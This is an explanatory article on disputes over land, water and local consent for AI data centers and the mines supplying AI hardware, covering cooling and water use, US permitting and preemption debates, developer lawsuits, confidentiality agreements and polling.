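# Land, water and consent conflicts over data centers and mining for AI hardware

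## What AI hardware needs from land and water, and who can refuse it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips housed in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The metals in the hardware come from mines, and data centers take land, water and electricity from the places around them. As the AI industry has grown, more people who live in those places have objected. By January 2026, Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the disputes, had counted at least 188 activist groups across the United States, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). Disputes over mines are older, and many arise on Indigenous peoples' lands.

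Demand for AI hardware is growing because developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, have relied on rapidly growing amounts of compute. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, along with the chips and data centers that supply it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Chips and algorithms have become much more efficient over the same period, but *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, cites estimates that the environmental impact of training still grew exponentially through 2025. Because this hardware needs physical sites, some researchers and officials see it as a way to regulate AI, an approach they call compute governance.

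### From mine to data center

AI servers and their supporting equipment use several mined metals, and mining some of them can damage land and water. Copper carries current and draws off heat, and an AI server needs more of it than an ordinary server. Copper mines can leak acid and heavy metals into soil and water. The solder on circuit boards contains tin. Studies cited in *Expert Assessment* found a disturbed seabed, poorer water and dying coral in Bangka Belitung, an Indonesian province that produces much of the world's tin. The tantalum in capacitors often comes from coltan, an ore mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where miners frequently start work without an environmental assessment and leave pits that cause landslides. Hard drives and some cooling equipment use rare earths in their magnets. Backup batteries use lithium, which producers extract from hard rock or from brine pumped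 from under salt flats.

Each server contains small amounts of metal (about a kilogram of copper, a third of a gram of tantalum), and most of the metal is used outside the chip. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect data centers to change mineral demand mainly through power infrastructure and electrical equipment.

Most of these places are far from the data centers. The United States imports all of the tantalum and gallium it uses, about 80% of its rare earths and 45% of its copper, according to the US Geological Survey's *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025). Governments call such materials critical minerals when they consider them economically important and their supply at risk of failing.

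Refining is more concentrated than mining. China refines over 90% of the world's gallium and rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Separating rare earths takes large amounts of solvent and leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. One study found raised levels of rare earths in the air downwind of the waste ponds at Baotou, China's largest rare earth center. Gallium is used in chips and efficient power supplies. Producers recover it mainly as a by-product of aluminum and zinc, so there are almost no gallium mines for a community to refuse. People near the source would have to refuse the bauxite or zinc mine instead.

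A chip plant turns refined materials into processors in more than a thousand steps, using some 300 chemicals. It rinses the wafers with ultra-pure water, and a large plant can use up to 38 million liters a day, more than many data centers. Its wastewater can contain hydrofluoric acid and "forever chemicals" that don't break down. According to *Measured from the feed*, the four largest designers of AI chips already took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so making more AI hardware depends on new factories that take years to build.

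By this stage a buyer may struggle to tell which mine a metal came from. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, contracts out its manufacturing. US rules require it to make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" into whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in its products came from Congo or a neighboring country. An inquiry into the country of origin doesn't establish whether the village near a mine agreed to it.

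### Megawatts and cooling

The finished chip goes into a data center, whose size is usually measured in megawatts, the rate at which it can draw electricity. The Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (2026), a guide for US local governments, equates 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) with the consumption of a million households. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site, the smallest that New York's 2026 order classes as "hyperscale", uses as much electricity as about 50,000 homes. Some planned campuses exceed a gigawatt and 1,000 acres, roughly the area of 245 Walmart Supercenters.

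Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. AI chips are packed so densely in their racks that moving air often can't carry the heat away, so operators increasingly pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The same liquid recirculates in a closed loop, which needs water only for the first fill and an occasional flush. But the loop only moves heat away from the racks, and the site's water use depends mostly on how that heat then leaves the building.

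An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of outside air. Some of the water evaporates, carrying away heat, and the operator has to keep replacing it. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air across sealed pipes. It loses almost no water but uses more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% compared with dry cooling when the grid is under the most strain in summer. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct water use of an evaporative tower at roughly 2 to 4 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, and that of full dry cooling near zero. Hybrid systems run dry most of the year and evaporate water on hot days. In cool climates, some operators cool with filtered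 outside air, which can save both water and electricity.

Towns therefore have reason to treat a developer's promise of "closed-loop" cooling with some care. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, warns that the term does not mean "zero-water", because a site can have sealed pipes inside and still evaporate water outside. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has closed-loop liquid cooling and will still need up to 8 million gallons a day when complete. Dry cooling doesn't eliminate water demand either, because it uses extra electricity and many power plants evaporate water, so part of the water use moves to wherever the plant is.

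The tradeoff may be easing because newer AI racks can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can supply coolant at that temperature whenever the outside air is below about 40°C. Most climates meet that condition for most of the year.

Figures for water use can measure either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and consumption is the part the user does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A data center with evaporative cooling consumes most of the water it withdraws, while homes return most of theirs through the sewer.

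### The permissions a US data center needs

No federal statute creates a permit specifically for data centers, according to Ungovr's *United States*, an online guide to permitting law. Siting (choosing a location and getting permission to build there) falls mainly to state and local governments, and no single agency is responsible for all of it. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center." The table lists the steps in their usual order, though several often run at the same time. The public comment periods are Utah's.

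| Step | Who can say no | What the neighbors get |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or leasing land | The owner | Nothing, and often no notice |
| Zoning and site plan | City council or county board | A hearing if the zoning has to change; often none if it doesn't |
| Water supply | The local water utility; a state agency if the project needs its own water right | 20 days to protest a new water right |
| Grid connection | The electric utility; for some large contracts, a state commission | Sometimes a public docket |
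| State environmental permits for air, stormwater and wastewater | The state agency | At least 30 days to comment on a draft air permit |

Developers commonly begin by scouting sites through third-party companies and asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so a county may not know which company it is dealing with. Some in the industry have begun to move away from this secrecy, and Microsoft has promised to stop using the agreements.

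Most of a local government's power over data centers comes from zoning, and the extent of that power depends on what the code already allows. In many places data centers are a "by-right" use, so a project that meets the written criteria is approved automatically. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* points out that officials then can't refuse the project or attach conditions to it. If the land needs rezoning or the code requires a special permit, elected officials can decide whether to approve the project. Harrisonburg, Virginia, switched from by-right approval to a system in which elected officials decide, as the National League of Cities (2025) reports. Such a switch also makes approval slower for developers. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) estimates that in Maryland a rezoning typically takes 12 to 24 months and a site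 plan 6 to 9.

State law limits local governments' power to refuse data centers. Michigan forbids local zoning that has the effect of totally prohibiting a land use, with rare exceptions, so a town there can set standards for data centers but can seldom ban them, according to the Michigan public broadcaster WKAR (2026). West Virginia has gone further and barred counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rules.

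Water and electric utilities can refuse data centers when they don't have the supply. Most data centers buy treated water from the local system. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority told an interviewer that "we just don't have the water". Utilities and regulators can also set conditions. Southern Nevada bans evaporative cooling in new developments. In Minnesota, a data center can't connect to the grid until it has an approved interconnection agreement and an electric service agreement.

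In some states, environmental review does not itself approve or reject a project. Minnesota's review gathers information to guide the agencies that issue permits, "without directly approving projects", according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. Georgia's review of large projects is similar, and local governments must wait for it to finish before they decide. A governor may be able to halt many projects at once. New York's governor has ordered a moratorium, a temporary halt, on new hyperscale data centers. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the US contractors' association AGC, lists a pause that the governor of Texas ordered until regulators audit projects there.

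### Federal land, trust land and other countries

On US federal land, an agency such as the Bureau of Land Management decides whether to lease the site. Its decision usually triggers federal environmental review, and the county's zoning matters much less. States can also remove land from the ordinary local process. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority applies its own plans and standards inside its project areas instead of the city's or county's.

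The US government holds title to trust land on behalf of a tribe or its members. To build there, a developer needs a lease from the tribe or those members, and normally approval from the Department of the Interior. State and local zoning generally does not apply. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Beyond Land Leases* (2026) encourages tribes to consider earning money by leasing land to data centers and selling them power. A tribe usually has no such control over land that is not held in trust, even where its people have lived, hunted or buried their dead for centuries.

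Outside the United States, national governments and courts tend to play a larger part. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly overturned Google's permit for a data center. Akinade and colleagues report that the Netherlands and Ireland have both imposed moratoriums on data centers. The difference from the United States is greater for mines, because in most countries the state owns the minerals underground, so a farmer or village that refuses to sell land may not stop the mine.

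### Consent, consultation, agreement and veto

Local consent is permission that a project must have from the people or government of the place it affects. Consultation is a duty to hear affected people before someone else decides. A negotiated agreement sets the terms of a project. In the United States it is often a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises payments, limits or services in return for support. A veto is the power to stop a project, and its holder may have no connection to the place.

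A county board might hold a hearing on rezoning farmland for a 200-megawatt data center, then approve it four to three. Because the board could have stopped the project by voting no, its approval would count as local consent, given by elected representatives. That consent would be lawful even if several board members had signed nondisclosure agreements and residents learned how much water the site would use only after the vote. But it would fail the Indigenous rights law standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which requires that a people agree without coercion, before any decision is made, and with full information.

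The state then takes comments on the diesel generators. Six hundred people object, but the emissions fall within legal limits, so the agency issues the permit. The agency may have consulted the public perfectly well. A downstream tribe with no trust land in the county gets a letter and a meeting. It says no, and the project continues. Like the people who objected to the generators, the tribe has been consulted but has not consented.

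A village next to the site has no vote on county zoning, but it hires a lawyer and wins a noise limit and a yearly payment. The agreement may be a good one, but if the village had held out, the developer could have built anyway and paid the village nothing. The water utility then finds that it can't supply the site on the hottest days of summer, and turns the developer down. Unless the developer changes the cooling or finds water elsewhere, this refusal ends a project the county had consented to, even though the utility never claimed to speak for anybody.

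People who accept these distinctions still disagree about who should make the final decision, and four positions dominate the argument. The first is that compute matters so much to economic growth and national security that state or national governments should get it built quickly and override local refusals. The second is that the communities that host data centers should decide, because they live with the consequences. The third is that neither mines nor data centers should go ahead on Indigenous peoples' lands without those peoples' consent, whatever other governments have approved. The fourth is that data center construction should stop everywhere until governments have regulated AI itself.

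## The case for building quickly and overriding local refusals

Supporters of this position want governments to treat compute as national infrastructure and get it built even where neighbors object. President Trump is the most prominent supporter. His July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), includes AI data centers in a plan to extend the country's lead in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. The view has some support in both parties. Saxby Chambliss, a former Republican senator from Georgia, and Kent Conrad, a former Democratic senator from North Dakota, made the case together in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores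 risk of outright data center bans* (2026).

### Why one county's refusal might matter to everyone

Chambliss and Conrad expect leadership in AI to determine "the economic and military balance of power for decades to come". On this view, a data center, like a port or a major power line, benefits people across the country wherever it stands. But the noise, the new substation and much of the demand for water stay in one county.

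That gives each county a reason to refuse, because its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, losing little of the benefit and avoiding most of the burden. If enough counties refuse, the capacity doesn't get built, even if most people would have wanted it. *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar complaint about whole states. Supporters conclude that a government large enough to count the benefits as well as the costs should decide.

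Chambliss and Conrad consider the matter urgent because of competition with China. They count more than 300 communities with moratoriums or bans. They write that China's latest five-year plan aims for a $1.4 trillion AI industry, and that the country intends to double its data center capacity by 2030. They call outright bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security".

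The case for building quickly rests on two arguments that are in tension. Much of the senators' article tries to show that host communities benefit. Newer cooling systems cut freshwater use by up to 70%, developers have pledged to cover extra energy costs, and a town that refuses forfeits construction jobs and tax revenue. *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers* (Christian Britschgi, Reason, 2026) reports Trump's blunter claim that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor". If that is right, communities that refuse are misjudging their own interests, and a developer should be able to win them over with better information or a better offer.

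The case for overriding local refusals requires that some places would lose by hosting a data center and that the country would gain more than they lose. Even then, the government could offer those places a share of the gain and ask again, so the argument supports compensation at least as well as compulsion. Supporters can answer that bargaining with hundreds of towns takes too long, which is why so much of their case depends on the race with China.

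Local refusals weaken the United States only if they delay or cancel projects, or push them abroad. Chambliss and Conrad undercut this part of the case when they tell towns not to bother with a ban because it "does not stop AI from being built". If a refused project is built two counties away, the country hasn't lost any capacity. The senators' proposals are also milder than their diagnosis. They want Congress to pass a single national AI framework and agencies to speed up data center permits and grid upgrades, but they don't ask anyone to take zoning away from towns.

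### Federal permits and federal land

Executive Order 14318, issued in July 2025, speeds up the approvals that federal agencies control. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also covers supporting projects such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories, typically when the developer commits at least $500 million. The order directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its rules to speed up permits under the pollution laws.

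Much of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they act. NEPA applies to projects "built, funded, or approved by the Federal Government", according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced in the law firm Rieders Travis's *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. It therefore doesn't cover a private data center that needs no federal money, land or permit. For projects NEPA does cover, the order asks agencies for more "categorical exclusions", classes of action that normally have no significant effect and so need no full study. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost is too small to trigger a review. A $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data center would be below that threshold.

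Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, estimates that the exclusions could save 12 to 18 months. But the developer with the $900 million loan would still have to persuade the county to rezone the land. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the order doesn't preempt state permits, zoning or energy regulation.

The Supreme Court had already made environmental reviews harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, opponents of a planned railway in Utah's Uinta Basin argued that the federal rail regulator should have studied the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. A lower court agreed, but the justices reversed its ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They held that NEPA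 doesn't require an agency to consider the effects of other projects "separate in time or place", and that judges owe agencies substantial deference over what a review covers.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes that NEPA challengers had never won in the Supreme Court, but welcomes the Court's firm rejection of lower courts that had enforced the law's procedures strictly enough to kill projects.

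A federal agency leasing out a site for a data center can now probably leave the gas wells that fuel the data center's power supply out of its environmental study. A power plant on the same site would be harder to leave out. Neighbors who sue over the missing wells will have a weaker case than they would have had before the 2025 ruling. The ruling doesn't affect a county's power to refuse a rezoning, because it concerns only what federal agencies must study.

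Federal land offers a more direct way around local refusal, because county zoning matters much less there. The July order tells the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites and lets the Defense Department lease out land on military bases. The federal government owns about 39% of Arizona, and Snell & Wilmer write that data center developers could get almost none of that land before the order. Projects on federal land still need water and usually a grid connection, and MultiState lists slow grid connections among the delays the order does little to fix. In July 2026, Rep. Rashida Tlaib and five colleagues introduced the *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives to bar AI data centers from federal land.

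### The December order's exception for data centers

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, created a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states that have them are to lose access to some federal broadband money. The order called for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state AI laws, but the draft may not preempt lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

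Readers of the order disagree about how much this exception protects. Snell & Wilmer conclude that the order leaves state and local rules on zoning, water and electricity rates intact, and that the task force and the funding conditions target laws about how AI models behave. The Regulatory Review reports that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that the funding provisions contain no such exception. The Center is right that the exception appears only in the part on draft legislation, but a county's noise limit is hardly an "AI law". It is less clear whether a state law that singled out AI data centers would count as one.

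The phrase about permitting reforms leaves more room for federal preemption. In *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, the AI Now Institute expects the administration to use the phrase to seek preemption for data centers. Snell & Wilmer also list it as a risk to state rules, because a broad permitting statute could override any that conflict with it.

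The White House didn't use that opening in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026. It asked Congress to leave states their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes, but to forbid them to regulate AI development. The zoning exception clearly covers a county that refuses a data center because of its noise, but it might not cover a state that refuses one in order to slow AI down.

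### Pipelines, power lines and cell towers

A president can't repeal a zoning ordinance by executive order without some authority from Congress or the Constitution. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump "already has the legal tools" to override state moratoriums. The AI Now Institute takes the possibility seriously enough to ask Congress to rule out using emergency powers against local zoning, in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*. Legislation would be a surer route, because Congress can displace state and local law on matters that affect interstate commerce.

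Congress has let federal regulators override state and local refusals for other infrastructure. The law firm Bracewell (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg Law article, cites fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves an interstate gas pipeline, local zoning can't block the route, and the company can take the land it needs by paying for it. States normally decide whether to approve power lines, but FERC can approve a line in a corridor that the Department of Energy has designated, even if a state has refused it.

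The case for federal override is weaker for data centers than for gas pipelines. A pipeline has to cross every county between the gas field and the customer, so one refusal can stop the whole project. A data center needs only one willing county with enough power and water, so no single town can hold up the national supply of compute. The argument for override becomes strong only if refusals spread so far that good sites run short. Congress would also have to create a federal override system from scratch, since no federal agency licenses data centers.

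Britschgi mentions a gentler precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It lets towns decide where cell towers go but doesn't let them prohibit wireless service or refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could forbid blanket bans while letting towns reject particular sites.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a much broader measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI systems. The text didn't mention data centers, but its definition of an AI system included hardware and utilities that use AI, and it exempted laws that streamline permitting and zoning. Center for American Progress Action argues in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability ...* that the ban would probably have stopped towns and states from restricting AI data centers. The group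 campaigns against Republicans, but the nonpartisan National Conference of State Legislatures gave a similar warning at the time. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law.

Narrower bills have struggled too. In March 2026, a House committee postponed its vote on H.R. 8037, which would shield data center permits from lawsuits over environmental review (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel*, 2026).

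### When states override towns

Local governments get their powers from the state, so a legislature can usually take zoning power back with an ordinary law. The Regulatory Review reports that West Virginia's legislature did so when it barred local limits on data centers, partly citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Other states narrow the grounds on which towns can refuse applications, or make towns process them faster.

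Supporters of override can point to housing, where this approach has worked fairly well. Local officials answer to neighbors who object to new apartments, but state lawmakers answer to a wider public that wants growth, so legislatures have been able to make towns accept backyard units and apartments on old commercial lots. Britschgi doubts that they will do the same for data centers, because the wider public has turned against data centers too. In surveys, large majorities oppose having one in their community, and more people would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center. Governors who once courted the industry are now issuing orders that restrict it.

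The case for override assumes that a larger electorate, able to see the benefits as well as the costs, would decide differently from the town. At the state level, that has often not happened. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused large data centers across the state. *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump demanded a reversal the next day and that Hochul refused within hours. This undercuts the assumption but doesn't refute the case for override, because an unpopular policy can still be right.

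### Developers' lawsuits

A developer can also challenge a refusal in court. Companies that already had permission when the rules changed have the strongest claims. In Trenton, Ohio, the city amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers, and Prologis, a real estate company, began developing a 250-megawatt project. In November 2026, about 80% of voters approved a charter amendment that prohibits data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued in federal court nine days after the vote (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). It claims "vested rights", meaning that a government can't withdraw a valid permit after the developer has spent heavily relying on it.

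A company whose application is still pending usually has a weaker legal claim. *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* (Petrus, 2026) reports that two companies sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in August 2026 over a moratorium that stopped their application. Other developers have accused local governments of singling them out and denying them due process. A federal judge dismissed one such challenge, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

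Two of these disputes are in New Jersey. In Andover Township, officials first planned to rezone an industrial site for a data center, then banned data centers after residents berated them at public meetings. The developer sued in July 2026. "We feel very good about our position," the mayor told Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*. In Monroe Township, Hexa Builders argues that a ban violates the First Amendment. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, has filed a brief opposing that claim. It says residents used their freedom of speech to oppose data centers and that Hexa Builders' buildings do not have the same right.

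A developer that wins one of these cases may save its own project, but a ruling on vested rights doesn't create a general right to build. The cost of the lawsuits may have more influence, because small towns often can't afford a long case and the threat of one can be enough to change a vote. Some governments also risk having to compensate property owners, as in Arizona, where Proposition 207 requires it when new land-use rules lower a property's value.

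### Bills to protect local zoning

Two House Republicans introduced bills in 2026 to strengthen local control. One of them, the *Local Control Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 9262, by Rep. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, would protect towns from federal lawsuits over data center denials. Bresnahan's office says towns have to choose between approving projects that residents don't want and draining their budgets in court. The bill would also require developers to sign a community benefit agreement to qualify for federal tax incentives. As described, the protection covers federal court, so developers could still sue in state court.

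The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), H.R. 10119, sponsored by Rep. Tom Barrett of Michigan, would bar federal agencies from acting to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local authority over data centers. It would also bar them from making federal money for a data center depend on a town giving up that authority. The bill covers only non-federal land, so agencies could still use federal land to get around local refusals. It also wouldn't stop a state from overriding its own towns. Its funding rule applies only to money for data centers, so the December order's threat to withhold broadband money would stand.

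Both sponsors of H.R. 9262 had voted for the House bill that contained the 2025 ban on state AI laws, as Center for American Progress Action points out. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* gave H.R. 9262 and the other data center bills then before Congress a slim chance of passing. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress takes office in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Since the November 2026 elections

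Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and voters favored restrictions in nearly every local ballot measure on data centers. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, cites a Newsweek analysis that found the members of Congress who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Some cities acted within days, including Edmond, Oklahoma, which voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

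The new majorities will probably be more interested in regulating data centers than in forcing towns to accept them. Senate Democrats had already blocked a bill making states consider new standards for who pays data centers' electricity costs, because their leader, Chuck Schumer, thought it "toothless". They preferred a bill requiring data centers of 150 megawatts or more to cover the grid costs they cause. Experts who spoke to Edwards also expect Democrats to pursue public disclosure and an end to nondisclosure agreements. Another attempt at a national moratorium is likely, but its prospects are unclear. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *What's Next For Data Centers After Midterm Setbacks?* were optimistic that developers would still make deals.

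*San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports that Trump was still insisting in late November that data centers be built in America. He can veto a moratorium, but a Democratic Congress is unlikely to send him a law that overrides local zoning. For the next two years, developers who want to get past a local refusal will probably have to rely on federal land, sympathetic states and the courts.

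## The case for letting host communities decide

Supporters of local control agree with those who would override it that a data center's benefits are national and many of its burdens are local. But they conclude that the people who will live with those burdens for decades should decide whether to accept them, and on what terms. State or federal officials may count the benefits more fully than a county board does, but they won't live beside the generators, and they can easily underestimate a lasting burden.

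Secrecy about these projects strengthens the case for letting residents decide. They can't judge an offer if they don't know which company is making it, how much water the site will use or what tax breaks the county has promised. A developer has little reason to tell them unless they can refuse the project. It then has to persuade them, which usually means giving them information.

People who argue that host communities should decide often conflate a right to keep projects out with a right to bargain for better terms. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in November 2026 about 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, chose to keep data centers out by overturning four rezonings covering some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, bargained instead and accepted two AI campuses in return for money and limits on noise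 and water.

A town's right to bargain over a project is easier to defend against the case for overriding local refusals than its right to keep the project out. A town that refuses only until the terms are good enough will accept any project whose gains exceed the town's losses, provided somebody passes on enough of the gain. Defending the right to keep projects out requires the stronger claim that a town may turn down even a generous offer, because choosing what kind of place to be is part of governing itself. But bargaining depends on that stronger right, because a town that must eventually approve the project can only negotiate the details.

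The same principle protects a town that wants a data center. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits statewide until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Anyone who objects when the federal government overrides a county's refusal should also be uneasy when a state blocks a project that a town wants.

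### How residents learn too late

A developer can secure a site before it applies for a permit. It can pay a farmer for an option, which is a right to buy the land later at an agreed price, without committing to the purchase. It can also file papers through a company with a generic name. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a half-day workshop in Atlanta, describes developers filing the same proposal in several towns at once to find the quickest approval or the most generous incentives. Georgia residents often learned of a project only from a zoning notice or a journalist.

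The Georgia study doesn't measure how often this happens, but Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby have counted nondisclosure agreements in Virginia. They sent records requests to every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data center and found agreements in 25 of 31, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Major tech companies also require the agreements of people selling land, according to the university's summary of an NBC News report.

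In Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, members of the state's economic development agency signed agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. The state-created board that negotiated the deal signed in January 2026 and approved the project on April 23, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the $3.6 billion campus in May. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives told residents that an environmental study had found negligible effects, but that the public couldn't see the study. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) quotes resident Shannon McManus as saying the information "should have been available before decisions were made, not after".

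Boyce weakens the claim that a power to refuse prevents secrecy. The board had that power, but its members had promised not to talk, so the power did nothing for the residents. The argument works only if officials cannot vote until the terms are public, or if residents can reverse the vote. Rogers and colleagues propose that developers file a notice of intent well before any application, publish their expected water and energy use, and hold community meetings, perhaps 60 to 120 days before the local hearings.

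Companies and officials have reasons for using confidentiality agreements. Applied Digital's chief executive said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public that plans for a new campus can be inside information under securities law, though he conceded that the agreements feel "sneaky to people". Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, told Type Investigations (2026) that companies comparing several states won't negotiate without the agreements, and that signing them lets her agency bring in more officials earlier.

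These reasons justify hiding a company's name for a while better than they justify hiding its water use. Yet WVTF (2026) reports that when a news outlet asked the Western Virginia Water Authority for its contracts with a data center, the authority blacked out how much water the site would use, citing a nondisclosure agreement. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without nondisclosure agreements and posted the contract, land appraisals and utility agreements online. That deal shows that investment doesn't always require secrecy, though other companies might have walked away under the same terms.

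Confidentiality agreements also weaken the officials who sign them. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, argues that officials who can't learn what a company has offered elsewhere can't use that information to get a better deal. Garofalo told Type Investigations that by the time the public hears, "there can be no further negotiation". Bourgeois responds that communities that don't want data centers should zone against them in advance. That is sensible, and local officials elsewhere give similar advice, but a small town can hardly write rules for every industry that might arrive. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from signing confidentiality agreements for data centers.

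### What people tell pollsters

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026. Its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found that 71% opposed having one nearby, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. In four identically worded polls by the news service Heatmap, opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to about three-quarters a year later, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) recorded a 12-point rise in about four months. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026) covers views of data centers' effects instead.

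| Survey in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, January | 8,512 adults | Are data centers mostly good or bad for each of five things? | 39% bad for the environment; 38% bad for home energy costs; 25% good for local jobs, 15% bad |
| Gallup, March | 1,000 adults, by telephone | Favor or oppose a data center in your area to support AI? | 71% oppose, 48% strongly |
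| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | Support or oppose new data centers in your area? (with a neutral option) | 61% oppose, 14% support, 25% neither |
| Heatmap, August (reported by NationofChange) | 2,045 registered voters, by text message | Support or oppose a new data center near where you live? | About 75% oppose |

Annenberg's neutral option probably explains much of the gap between its result on local construction and those of the other two surveys. Pew's figures don't measure consent, because someone can think data centers are bad for the environment and still accept one for the tax revenue. Most respondents are also predicting how they would feel about a nearby data center rather than reporting how they feel about one they know is there. Only 8% of Americans know for certain that they live near a data center, although about 38% live within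 five miles of one, according to Fortune (2026).

The self-government argument depends on people objecting to local burdens. If they object to AI companies instead, quieter fans won't win them over. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants in a survey experiment. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data center. Annenberg's results suggest otherwise. Views of AI barely changed while local opposition rose sharply, and heavy users of AI opposed data centers about as often as people who never used it (60% and 64%). Distrust of the industry may explain why data centers start out less popular than nuclear plants, but it can't easily explain the sudden rise in opposition.

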